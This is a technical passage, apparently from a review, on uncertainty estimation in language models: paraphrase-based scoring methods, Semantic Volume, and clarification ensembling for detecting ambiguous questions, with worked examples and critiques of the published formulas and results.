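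The starting AUROC of 0.5 makes the gain look larger than it is, because the baseline gave every answer 100% confidence. The model's own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.741. Rewording also cut accuracy from 74.2% to 61.9%, perhaps because, as Yang and colleagues suggest, some rewrites destroyed the meaning of the question. Answers to garbled questions tend to vary, which makes these new errors easy to detect and may have inflated the AUROC. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, barely changed, from 0.517 to 0.512. It improved much more for Llama-2-13B, from 0.983 to 0.714.

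Yang and colleagues also compared rewriting with sampling several answers to the original wording. With sampling turned on, rewriting raised Mistral-7B's AUROC on ARC-Challenge from 0.600 to between 0.820 and 0.864, depending on the prompt. It lowered Llama-2-13B's AUROC with all four prompts on all three datasets, for example from 0.865 to between 0.741 and 0.845 on ARC-Easy. Rewriting probably helps most when a model gives nearly the same answer on every try, since sampling then produces little variation to measure.

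### Weighting the paraphrases

The full name of SPUQ is "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification". Besides paraphrasing, Gao and colleagues tried three other changes. They added "dummy tokens" such as blank lines or extra question marks, changed the temperature, and varied the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They then computed a confidence for the original answer y₀:

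c = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an altered input, yᵢ is its answer, and s measures how similar two texts are. An altered question gets more weight if it stays close to the original. Suppose the two Jay-Z paraphrases answered "no" have weights of 0.95 and 0.8, and the two answered "yes" have weights of 0.8 and 0.7. The confidence in "no" is then 1.75/3.25 = 0.54, compared with 0.5 without weighting.

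The weights reduce the effect of bad paraphrases on the score, but this would be a drawback in an ambiguity detector. If one rewrite of the snake question named the 2016 film and got the answer "Johansson", the formula would give that answer less weight because the rewrite differed in meaning from the original.

Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering datasets. Expected calibration error was about half that of ordinary sampling and the other baselines, with reductions of 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On a summarisation task, it fell from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. Most of the benefit came from the first five altered inputs. They chose the settings for each test using 30 examples. In their five tuning runs for GPT-4 on one dataset, every chosen setting also raised the temperature, so the change in wording wasn't the only source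 of the improvement.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Later work supports their basic idea but not any particular formula. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's visible output. None was consistently the best, but methods that compared candidate answers or combined several signals generally did well.

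### More paraphrases or more answers?

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, ruled out the possibility that the gains from paraphrasing come simply from having more answers to compare. They fixed the total number of answers and changed only how they divided them among paraphrases. They used the first 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and the first 1,000 from Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries that AmbigQA draws on.

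With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to a single paraphrase predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790. One answer to each of six paraphrases raised this to 0.849, which was better than twelve answers to one paraphrase (0.835). On Natural Questions, the figures were 0.668, 0.696 and 0.692. Paraphrasing and raising the temperature both improved the scores, but only raising the temperature reduced accuracy. These results are the best evidence that rewording a question gives more information about a model's reliability than sampling another answer to the same wording.

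Cox and colleagues measured spread by turning each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. The total variance of these vectors splits into two parts, much as entropy does:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between the paraphrases' average answers

They label uncertainty between paraphrases as epistemic and uncertainty within a paraphrase as sampling uncertainty, the reverse of the labels Hou and colleagues use for clarified questions. They reason that all the paraphrases have the same meaning, so a model that has understood it should treat them alike.

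Some between-paraphrase variance appears by chance, because the averages of small groups of answers differ a little even when a model draws every answer from the same distribution. With n answers per paraphrase, the share of total variance expected by chance is about 1/n, so only the excess over 1/n is evidence of sensitivity to wording. The table shows how Cox and colleagues' results for Llama 2 (7B) on TriviaQA changed as they divided twelve answers in different ways. The base model has no chat training.

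| Paraphrases × answers each | AUROC, base model | AUROC, chat model | Between-paraphrase share, chat model | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 | 0.792 | – | – |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 46.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 53.5% | 50.0% |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but clearly helped the chat model, which was also more sensitive to wording. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models depend too much on exact phrasing. The raw share of variance between paraphrases can be misleading. In the table, it is more than half with six paraphrases, but chance would produce almost all of that.

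With two paraphrases, the chat model's share of between-paraphrase variance was lower on Natural Questions (32.1%) than on TriviaQA, even though Natural Questions probably has more ambiguous questions. This is only weak evidence against ambiguity being the main cause of that variance, because the datasets differ in other ways and the gap disappeared with six paraphrases.

### Which questions could have led to this answer?

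The other methods measure how much the answers vary across rewrites. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite direction and consider which rewrites could have led to a given answer. They argue that paraphrases can reveal errors without an answer key because the true answer doesn't depend on the wording, so any change in the model's answer must come from the model.

They prove a version of this for functions that output a single number. Let f* be the true function and f̂ the model. Make small random changes of size σ to the input, in directions that leave f* unchanged. The variance of the model's output is then approximately

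Var(f̂) / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² sin²θ

The gradient ∇f̂ gives the direction and rate of the model's fastest change, and θ is the angle between ∇f̂ and the true function's gradient. A large variance means that the model is relying on the wrong features of the input. But a model can also rely on the wrong features and have a small variance if its output barely changes, for example if it gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing. The argument also assumes that there is only one true answer. If a model switches from Holloway to Johansson on the snake question, its answer has changed, but neither name is wrong.

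To compute the score, Song and colleagues measure the similarity of every pair of questions and every pair of answers. They divide each row of the two similarity tables by its sum, which gives matrices of probabilities P_x for the questions and P_y for the answers. Then

P(xᵢ | yⱼ) = (P_y P_x)[j, i]

score = −Σ P(xᵢ | yᵢ) log₂ P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

The matrix product describes two random steps, first from answer j to a similar answer, then from that answer's question to a similar question.

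Suppose there are ten versions of a question and each pair has a similarity of 0.8. If all the answers are the same, every probability in the sum is 0.1 and the score is 3.32 bits. If the answers have nothing in common, each probability is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 0.122 and the score is 3.70 bits. But if the similarity measure rates the ten questions as identical, the score is 3.32 bits whatever the answers are. The method can therefore detect disagreement among the answers only if the measure rates the paraphrases as at least slightly different in meaning. Paraphrases that drift in meaning make the score in this example more sensitive to disagreement, whereas SPUQ gives them less weight.

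Song and colleagues tested the score with GPT-3.5-Turbo and nine ChatGPT paraphrases per question. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.788 on TriviaQA, 0.703 on Natural Questions and 0.780 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.579, 0.661 and 0.518. But the lead over the strongest competing method was about 0.05 or less on four of the five datasets, and each figure had a margin of error of around 0.05. A version of the score that worked in the usual direction instead of backwards did almost as well on TriviaQA, at 0.786, but worse on MMLU, at 0.710.

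The results improved further when Song and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with more varied rewrites. Their algorithm swaps keywords for synonyms or for broader or narrower terms, deletes words, and joins pieces of different rewrites. Many of these changes can alter the meaning. For example, deleting "1967" from "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film *The Jungle Book*?" makes a clear question ambiguous.

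Changes in meaning matter less when rephrasing is used to predict errors. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) gave a small model an image and a larger model's answer to a question about it, and had the small model write new questions that should have the same answer. Agreement across these questions predicted accuracy even though many of them were not valid paraphrases. Such mistakes are a bigger problem for detecting ambiguity, because there would be no way to tell whether a second interpretation came from the original question or from the rewrite.

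### Pooling paraphrases into a set of answers

A system that is unsure can also return several answers. Conformal prediction chooses a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice question, each option gets a score of 1 minus its probability. The system uses questions with known answers to find the threshold that 90% of the correct options' scores fall below. For a new question, a threshold of 0.7 would return every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds if the new questions are statistically interchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, and rewording the new questions can break this condition.

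Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, averaged the scores of each answer option over several paraphrases of the question. They also replaced the model's own probabilities with those of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In their most informative test, they set the threshold on original questions and applied it to reworded ones, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and five datasets with six options per question.

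With the model's probabilities for a single wording, the sets contained the right answer 91.4% of the time and had 2.89 options on average. Averaging the probabilities over six paraphrases reduced the sets to 2.04 options, but they then contained the right answer only 86.1% of the time, below the 90% target. The sets also became less stable, since rewording a question changed an average of 0.58 options, up from 0.36. Simple averaging methods like SPUQ may have the same problems.

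The trained classifier did much better, with 1.37 options and 89.6% coverage without paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to both training and scoring reduced the size only slightly, to 1.33, so most of the improvement in size came from the classifier, as Xin and colleagues say. With the same trained classifier, averaging did make the sets more stable, reducing the difference from 0.20 to 0.17 options.

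To extend the guarantee to reworded questions, they assume that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same range of results as paraphrasing the original. Ambiguous questions could violate this assumption. If a rewrite of the snake question names the 1967 film, faithful paraphrases of it will never ask about the 2016 film. The datasets also mark only one option as correct, so a set containing both Holloway and Johansson would count as one right answer and one unnecessary one.

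### Clear questions with different answers

Models often change their answers when a clear question is reworded, so disagreement across paraphrases doesn't reliably show that a question is ambiguous. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models and four datasets in *Same Question, Different Answers*, and they screened their paraphrases unusually carefully. They discarded any that overlapped too much with the original wording. They then kept a paraphrase only if a language model judged that it asked for the same information and a second model judged that it and the original entailed each other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. The models answered without random sampling, so differences in their answers came from the wording.

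Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results, meaning that a model was right on one version and wrong on another, or declined to answer one. Small models had the highest rates, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave conflicting results on 30% of the sets from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 15% of those from GSM8K (school maths problems).

The GSM8K result is especially strong evidence against treating spread as a sign of ambiguity. Each problem has one numerical answer, and few can have a reasonable second interpretation. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning despite the checks, but this is unlikely to explain conflicts in 15% of the sets. For ordinary factual questions, answers often conflict because the model fails to retrieve something it has learned. In some cases, models answered an additional 30% of questions correctly on at least one paraphrase.

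Rewording a question can change newer models' answers too. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite to judge whether work tasks were exposed to automation. It reworded the instructions in three ways without changing the rules, and between 11% and 16% of the yes-or-no labels changed.

Two other studies found more stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that paraphrasing 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable change in four models' overall choices. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases had little effect on the model's estimates, although changing the order of the evidence did affect them. These results can be reconciled with the others. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, overall accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points because gains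 on some questions offset losses on others. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the answer to a particular question is stable, and an ambiguity detector has to judge questions one at a time.

### Ambiguous questions with the same answer

The opposite failure occurs when a model answers "Holloway" to every paraphrase of the snake question. Yang and colleagues' explanation suggests roughly when to expect this. Suppose the model's own probabilities are 95% for Holloway and 5% for Johansson. If the rewrites shift the margin between the two answers half as much as the explanation assumes, only one paraphrase in 362 will produce "Johansson". Ten paraphrases will all produce "Holloway" about 97% of the time, compared with 60% for ten random samples. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the same rewrites will produce "Johansson" 40% of the time. Mild paraphrases therefore reveal a second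 interpretation mainly when the model was already close to choosing it.

Paraphrasing may also resolve the ambiguity before the model answers. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) describes how GPT-4 repeatedly rephrased "Was Abraham Lincoln born on an even day?" and converged on one explanation of "even day" by the third round. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.708 with small rule-based changes and 0.637 with paraphrases from a language model.

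*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) draws the reverse inference, treating the same wrong answer to most paraphrases of a question as a possible sign that the question is inherently ambiguous. Depending on the model, 60% to 75% of the questions fitted this pattern. But a model that has learned something false will also repeat it however the question is worded, so the pattern can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a confident mistake.

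Whether a model's answers agree or disagree across paraphrases doesn't settle whether the question is ambiguous. Perfect paraphrases of the snake question would all be as ambiguous as the original, so a model that responds only to meaning would have a between-paraphrase term of zero. Any uncertainty about which film the user meant would appear within each paraphrase, where ordinary sampling could already detect it.

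A between-paraphrase term above what chance would produce therefore means that the wording affected the model's answers or that a paraphrase changed the meaning. Ambiguity can make the first more likely, since a small change in wording may change the answer when a model's answers are split between two films. The answer can change just as easily when they are split between two guesses about Mowgli. Disagreement across paraphrases is therefore good evidence that an answer is unreliable but only weak evidence that the question is ambiguous, and agreement is little reason to think the question is clear. Disagreement may also become a weaker sign of ambiguity as models improve. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers across paraphrases, which would reduce the spread for ambiguous questions without making them less ambiguous.

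## Extending the question with concrete context

A query extension keeps the core question but adds specific context. The snake question, for example, could become "Who voiced Kaa in Disney's 1967 cartoon?" or "Who voiced the python in the 2016 remake?", while a good paraphrase would still not specify the film. If a model writes many extensions of a question and they are about different things, the question was probably ambiguous.

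Semantic Volume, Li and colleagues' method, measures how widely the extensions spread, without having a model answer them. Yang and colleagues' expansion prompt also made questions more detailed, but their method then collected an answer to each version and compared the answers.

Leaving out the answers could help because a model that always answers "Holloway" might still write extensions about both films. Also, Tomov and colleagues' proof that answer probabilities can't separate ambiguity from ignorance doesn't apply to a score that ignores answers. But such a score can't show whether the differences between two extensions would change the answer.

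Li and colleagues prompt the model for a paraphrase "with a contextual expansion" that keeps the core meaning. The added context should be "diverse" but also "concrete and specific", with no placeholders. The model generates each extension without seeing the others, so it can't deliberately vary them, and a second interpretation appears only if random sampling produces it. If each extension has a 95% chance of being about the 1967 film, there is a 36% chance that all of 20 extensions will be about that film.

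### Measuring spread as a volume

In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote 20 extensions of each question. A smaller model then turned each extension into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Li and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so that the vectors differ only in direction.

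With two extensions, let V be the matrix whose columns are the two vectors, and let θ be the angle between them. Multiplying V by its transpose gives a table of similarities, called the Gram matrix:

VᵀV = [1, cos θ; cos θ, 1]

det(VᵀV) = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

This determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that has the two vectors as sides. It is 1 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.25 at 30 degrees, 0.030 at 10 degrees and 0 when they point the same way. The score is the natural logarithm of the determinant, so these four cases score 0, −1.39, −3.50 and minus infinity. The formula extends to any number of vectors. With three, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, which explains the method's name.

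Li and colleagues make two changes before computing the final score. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce the embeddings to 10 dimensions. They also add a tiny number, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, because two identical extensions would otherwise make the determinant zero. Writing Ṽ for the reduced vectors and I for the identity matrix, the score is

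Semantic Volume = log det(ṼᵀṼ + εI)

The higher the score, the further apart the extensions are.

### A determinant that is always zero

With 20 extensions and 10 dimensions, the determinant without ε is zero for every question, even if no two extensions are alike. This is because 20 vectors in 10 dimensions can't fill a 20-dimensional volume, just as three arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper can't enclose a three-dimensional one.

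A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. The Gram matrix has 20 of them here, and at least ten are exactly zero. Adding ε to the diagonal adds ε to each eigenvalue, so the score becomes

score = 10 log ε + Σ log(λᵢ + ε), summed over the other ten eigenvalues λᵢ

The term 10 log ε equals −230.3 and is the same for every question as long as the numbers of extensions and dimensions stay fixed, so it doesn't change the ranking of the questions. A threshold tuned on the same scores shifts by the same amount, so the reported accuracy doesn't change either.

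It does contradict the paper's account of ε. Li and colleagues describe ε as a safeguard that doesn't affect the measurement, and they show that it is negligible next to the largest eigenvalue. But the relevant comparison is with the smallest eigenvalues. Ten of these are zero, so every question would score minus infinity without ε.

Adding one more extension per question lowers every score by about 23, so a threshold tuned for 20 extensions won't work for 21. The calculation also needs 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can be thousands of times larger than ε, which would turn the ten constant terms into noise. It is simpler to use the determinant of the 10 × 10 matrix ṼṼᵀ, which has the ten useful eigenvalues and none of the forced zeros.

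The ranking can change if some of the ten remaining eigenvalues are also close to zero. This happens when fewer than ten of the extensions are distinct, and each additional near-zero eigenvalue then lowers the question's score by about 23 points. Li and colleagues report that exact repetition is rare, which is plausible for extensions of 30 or 40 words.

A more serious problem is what the sum of logarithms rewards. Suppose that half the extensions of the snake question name the 1967 film, half name the 2016 film, and they are otherwise almost identical. The eigenvalue for the direction between the two films might be 1 and the other nine 0.01. Leaving out the constant, the score is

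log 1 + 9 log 0.01 = −41.4

Now take a clear question whose extensions all follow one interpretation but mention different background details. If these details spread the vectors a little in every direction, all ten eigenvalues might be 0.05, and the score is

10 log 0.05 = −30.0

The clear question scores higher, even though its extensions vary less than half as much in total (the eigenvalues add up to 0.5, compared with 1.09). The formula gives a higher score to variation in many directions than to one large gap, and a question with two clean interpretations may produce only the gap. These eigenvalues are invented, but a prompt that asks for diverse details makes variation in many directions likely enough to worry about, even for a clear question.

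### The link to entropy

Li and colleagues justify the formula by connecting it to differential entropy, the version of entropy used for continuous quantities such as vectors. They assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud around a central point. If the cloud has d dimensions and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far it extends in each direction, its entropy is

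H = ½(log det Σ + d log 2π + d)

Only log det Σ differs between questions. Li and colleagues argue that Semantic Volume equals the entropy apart from a constant, and that the two would therefore classify questions identically.

Their proof has a gap. It treats the length of every embedding as roughly √Tr(Σ), where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the extensions. This would be right if the embeddings were centred on zero, but the theorem centres them on the original question. The approximation also leaves a term, n log(n/Tr(Σ)) for n extensions, which the proof drops as a constant even though Tr(Σ) varies from question to question.

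A simpler argument fixes most of this. Standard PCA subtracts the average vector before reducing the dimensions. If Li and colleagues' version does too, ṼṼᵀ/20 is the covariance matrix of the reduced extensions, and the sum of the ten logarithms is twice the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to those extensions, plus a number that is the same for every question.

The result still depends on the extensions being roughly Gaussian. To check whether they are, Li and colleagues measured how far each extension lies from the centre of its cloud, scaled by the covariance, and compared the squared distances with the chi-square distribution that a Gaussian would produce. The fit exceeded their R² threshold of 0.8 for 90.5% of the CLAMBER questions.

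That figure is weak evidence for the Gaussian assumption, because the test estimates the centre and covariance from the same 20 vectors it then checks. The squared distances will therefore average about 10, the value expected for a Gaussian in 10 dimensions, whatever the true distribution is. A Gaussian also has a single peak, whereas the extensions of an ambiguous question should form a separate group for each interpretation. The assumption is therefore least plausible for the questions the method is meant to find. A Gaussian fitted to the snake questions about both films would put much of its probability between the two groups, where there are no extensions.

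### Results on ambiguous questions

Li and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 CLAMBER queries and 5,000 AmbigQA questions. Half of each set is ambiguous. The table compares the method with two other ways of measuring spread among the same kind of extensions, and with a detector that labels every question ambiguous. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CLAMBER accuracy | CLAMBER F1 | AmbigQA accuracy | AmbigQA F1 |
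|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Lexical similarity of extensions | 52.8 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 24.9 |
| Semantic entropy of extensions | 50.2 | 62.8 | 51.4 | 61.3 |
| Semantic Volume | 58.0 | 69.1 | 55.7 | 67.6 |

Semantic Volume has the best score in every column, but its F1 is only 2.4 points above the always-ambiguous detector on CLAMBER and 0.9 points above it on AmbigQA. Its margin in accuracy is larger, at 8.0 points above guessing on CLAMBER and 5.7 on AmbigQA.

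When a test set has equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, accuracy and F1 together determine how often a detector flags each kind. By this calculation, Semantic Volume flagged about 94% of the ambiguous questions and 78% of the clear ones on CLAMBER, and about 92% and 81% on AmbigQA. A system that asked the user to clarify every flagged question would needlessly ask about roughly four out of five clear questions. If one question in five were ambiguous and the CLAMBER rates held, only about 23% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous, compared with 20% if the system picked questions at random.

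Some of this is due to the threshold. Li and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 100 labelled questions, and a weak detector can raise its F1 by flagging almost everything. A higher threshold would flag fewer clear questions but miss more ambiguous ones, and it might have been more accurate. Li and colleagues mention that the threshold could instead be tuned for accuracy, or set at the median score if no labels are available.

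Li and colleagues report AUROC for their experiments on sampled answers but not for those on ambiguity. Using the yes-or-no labels as scores gives an AUROC of 0.58 on CLAMBER and 0.557 on AmbigQA. The raw scores probably give a somewhat higher AUROC, since they carry more information than the labels.

Simply asking a model was almost as accurate as Semantic Volume. ChatGPT got 57.3% on CLAMBER when prompted to reason before answering, and GPT-4o got 54.9% on AmbigQA when given a few worked examples. Semantic Volume's leads of 0.7 and 0.8 points are about the size of the sampling error for datasets this large. It also uses 20 extensions per question, although fewer might be enough. Going from five extensions to 20 raised accuracy on CLAMBER from 56.8% to 58.1% with a larger embedding model from the same family, and from 57.7% to 58.4% with a model from a different family.

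To compute semantic entropy in these experiments, Li and colleagues grouped the extensions by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, without sampling any answers. The standard grouping test checks whether two statements entail each other, but questions aren't statements. If each extension adds a different detail, the test may also put nearly all 20 in separate groups, which would give both clear and ambiguous questions an entropy close to the maximum of 4.3 bits. The poor result is therefore evidence against using semantic entropy to measure spread among extensions, not against its usual use on answers.

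The lexical similarity figures for AmbigQA are odd because they imply that the method flagged only about 17% of the ambiguous questions, although a threshold tuned for F1 could have flagged every question and scored 66.7. Either the researchers set this baseline's threshold differently or the tuning went wrong. In both cases, Semantic Volume's 43-point lead in F1 is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

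### What the extensions contain

Li and colleagues print five extensions for each of six questions. Three of the questions are clear and scored in the lowest 5%, and three are ambiguous and scored in the highest 5%. These examples show the method at its best, since this way of choosing them excludes any clear question with a high score.

The clear questions are about well-known films and songs. For "Who plays harry in the amazing spider man 2?", the five extensions are almost word-for-word copies of one another. They all give the year 2014, the director Marc Webb and the lead actor Andrew Garfield, and identify Harry as the childhood friend who becomes the Green Goblin. The score is low because the question is clear, but also because the model has plenty of information about the film and picks the same facts every time.

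The method works as intended on "What is the theme of Togetherness?" CLAMBER's clarifying question is whether the user means the TV show or togetherness in general. Two of the extensions are about the HBO series and one is about human relationships, so both interpretations appear. The other two are about a novel and a jazz album of the same name, which look invented. One extension calls the HBO series Danish, although its creators are American and it is set in Los Angeles. The question would deserve a high score without these additions, but they probably raised the score further.

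The question "What do you call a ten sided shape?" is ambiguous because the shape could be flat or solid. All five extensions shown ask about a polygon, so the answer to each is "decagon". Li and colleagues argue that two of them introduce three-dimensional analogies by mentioning a pagoda and crystals, but those extensions refer to the profile of a pagoda and the cross-section of a crystal, which are both flat. The other 15 extensions might include a solid shape. Judging from the five shown, the high score comes from the background details, which range from a geometry lesson to the logo of the Detroit Red Wings and a seven-sided British 50 pence coin.

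The label is correct here, but the extensions don't show why. Tang and colleagues treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, and by that standard all five extensions are equivalent. A clear question could get a high score in the same way. Extensions of "What is 2+3?" might involve apples, a school test and a carpenter's measurements, but the answer would always be 5.

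"What is the cure for Cured?" raises a different problem. CLAMBER's clarifying question is whether "Cured" is a medical condition or a song. The extensions describe a disease in a series of novels, a genetic disorder named after a Dr. Elena Cured, a horror film, a video game and an autoimmune disorder that makes seriously ill people feel healthy. Most of these look made up, and none is a song. Li and colleagues interpret the variety as evidence of ambiguity, but a model that doesn't recognize the name and has to supply concrete details anyway would probably also produce it. Given a clear question about an obscure person, the model could likewise invent a different biography each time.

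So a model's lack of knowledge can raise this score too, just as it raises the entropy of sampled answers. Here, though, the lack of knowledge that matters is in the model writing the extensions, which may not be the model that answers the user. CLAMBER partly hides this problem because it labels questions about invented things as ambiguous, so a detector is scored as correct for flagging them. These questions can't explain much of the result, however. If they make up 12% of the ambiguous queries, as in the full dataset, and Semantic Volume flagged all of them, excluding them would lower its accuracy only from 58.0% to about 57.6%, with ambiguous and clear questions still weighted equally.

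### The same formula applied to answers

Li and colleagues also applied the formula to ordinary response sampling to predict whether an answer is wrong. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions, half of them correctly. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 more answers at temperature 1, embedded them and computed the volume of the embeddings in 20 dimensions.

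Semantic Volume worked much better here. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. Its accuracy was 72.4% and its F1 75.5%, which imply that it flagged about 85% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.649 for semantic entropy. With the larger Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, its AUROC stayed at 0.797, but lexical similarity's rose to 0.787.

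The same formula separates right from wrong answers fairly well but barely separates clear from ambiguous questions. This suggests that the extensions are a large part of the problem, although the two tasks differ in more than the texts being compared, and AmbigQA's labels are noisy. A sampled answer such as "Spain" contains little besides the answer, while an extension contains the question, perhaps an interpretation, and a lot of added background, which the embedding mixes together.

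With short answers, ε also begins to affect the ranking. Li and colleagues illustrate a low score with a question about which country the River Ebro is in, and all five sampled answers they print are "Spain". Exact repetition is not rare for such questions, and each repeated answer adds a zero eigenvalue.

To see the effect, suppose that different answers have vectors at right angles, and ignore the PCA step. If 20 answers split evenly between two names, the nonzero eigenvalues are 10 and 10, and the score is

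log 100 + 18 log ε = −409.9

If 18 answers agree and the other two are different mistakes, the nonzero eigenvalues are 18, 1 and 1, and the score is

log 18 + 17 log ε = −388.5

The set with two stray mistakes scores 21 points higher than the even split. For short answers, the score is therefore close to a count of the different answers, like Cole and colleagues' diversity measure, and it underrates even splits for the same reason. Semantic entropy reverses the ranking, with 1 bit for the even split and 0.57 bits for the other set. Li and colleagues describe semantic entropy as a special case of their measure, which can't be strictly true if the two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders.

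They propose using both versions together. A system would first measure the spread of the sampled answers. If the spread was high, the system would check the extensions and either ask the user to clarify or, if the question seemed clear, look up the missing facts. If it flagged questions at the rates seen in the ambiguity experiments, it would treat the question as ambiguous in most of the cases where the model only lacked knowledge. It would also never check questions that the model answers the same way every time, which would lose the main advantage of measuring spread among questions.

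### Clarifications instead of extensions

Another method, CLARA (Rosseeuw, Bahaj and Ghogho, 2025), avoids some of the irrelevant detail. According to Tang and colleagues, it has a model generate several clarifications of the input and treats the diversity of their meanings as the sign of ambiguity. A clarification of the snake question needs to name a film, but it doesn't need to mention the director or the plot. Differences between clarifications should therefore reflect interpretation more than differences between extensions do.

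The approach still depends on the model generating more than one interpretation. When a question is already clear, a model that has to clarify it may also add a restriction the user never intended. AmbigQA's human workers did this too when they split "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" into separate questions about the first person and the first woman. Tang and colleagues rejected the second question because it changes the scope of the original.

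Tang and colleagues tested CLARA's dispersion score against a stricter target than the ambiguity it was designed to detect: whether a particular model could reliably answer at least two interpretations of a question. Most of the four existing methods they compared, including CLARA, did little better than guessing. This suggests that varied clarifications are a poor guide to how many answers a model knows, but it isn't a fair test of whether CLARA finds ambiguous questions. Tang and colleagues note that these methods do well when the labels depend only on the question.

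An older system for robots has the same name but measures how much its outputs vary. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) left the user's command unchanged and varied the worked examples in the prompt and the order in which the prompt listed the objects in the room. Given the command "pick a block" and three coloured blocks, the robot planned to pick the yellow block in one sample, the red in another and the blue in a third. The uncertainty score was the average distance between these actions.

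With an early OpenAI model, the score separated clear commands from all others with an AUROC of 0.870, though a simple entropy measure reached 0.867. The other commands included both ambiguous and impossible ones, and the spread of actions didn't distinguish between the two. Park and colleagues needed a separate step in which the model judged whether the robot could do the task.

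## Comparing answers across explicit clarifications

Two versions of a question can differ in meaning and still have the same answer. Having a model answer both versions can show whether the difference matters. Hou and colleagues used this idea in a method called input clarification ensembling, and several later attempts to distinguish ambiguity from a model's lack of knowledge build on it.

### How clarification ensembling works

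A clarification model first writes a list of clarifications, each of which should select one interpretation. The main test on AmbigQA used GPT-4, with 16 similar questions as worked examples in the prompt. The prompt also lists common causes of ambiguity, such as unclear people, dates and places. The model must write at least two clarified questions or reply "No clarification needed". Because it writes the whole list at once, it can make the second clarification differ from the first, whereas a second interpretation appears among Li and colleagues' extensions only by chance.

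A second model then answers each clarification ten times at temperature 0.5. Another prompt groups the answers by meaning. The program then pools the answers and splits their entropy into its two terms. The between-rewrite term is the ambiguity score.

Suppose a model answers the original snake question with "Holloway" ten times out of ten, so response sampling measures 0 bits of entropy. If the same model answers "Johansson" every time the question names the 2016 film, the pool holds ten of each name. The pool's entropy is 1 bit, all from the difference between the clarifications. The main advantage over response sampling is that the model doesn't have to give both answers to the original question. It only has to be able to give each one when the question is clarified.

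The "total uncertainty" in this method is the entropy of the pooled answers, not the uncertainty of the answer a user would see. In the example it is 1 bit, even though the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The total also depends on the weight given to each clarification. Later versions of the method weight them all equally. If 95% of the people who ask about the snake mean the 1967 film, the right weights would give 0.286 bits instead of 1.

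When the samples are small, a model's lack of information about the subject can raise the ambiguity score. For example, such a model might generate a different name every time. Ten answers to each of two clarifications would then give 20 different names, so the pooled entropy would be log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits and the within-rewrite term would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the highest score that two clarifications can produce, even though the clarifications had no effect on the answers.

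Hou and colleagues drop a clarification if the model refuses to answer it all ten times. Otherwise, they spread the refusals evenly over the other answers, which should raise the within-rewrite term unless those answers are all the same. For example, nine refusals and one "Johansson" are counted as ten answers of "Johansson", which makes the model look certain.

### Aleatoric, epistemic or neither

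The method works like an ensemble of separately trained models, but with the labels "ambiguity" and "missing knowledge" swapped. Training is meant to fill gaps in each model's knowledge, and when it fails, the models usually fail in different ways, so disagreement between them is a sign of missing knowledge. Clarifications instead remove ambiguity, each in a different way, so if the answers differ across clarifications, the question is probably ambiguous.

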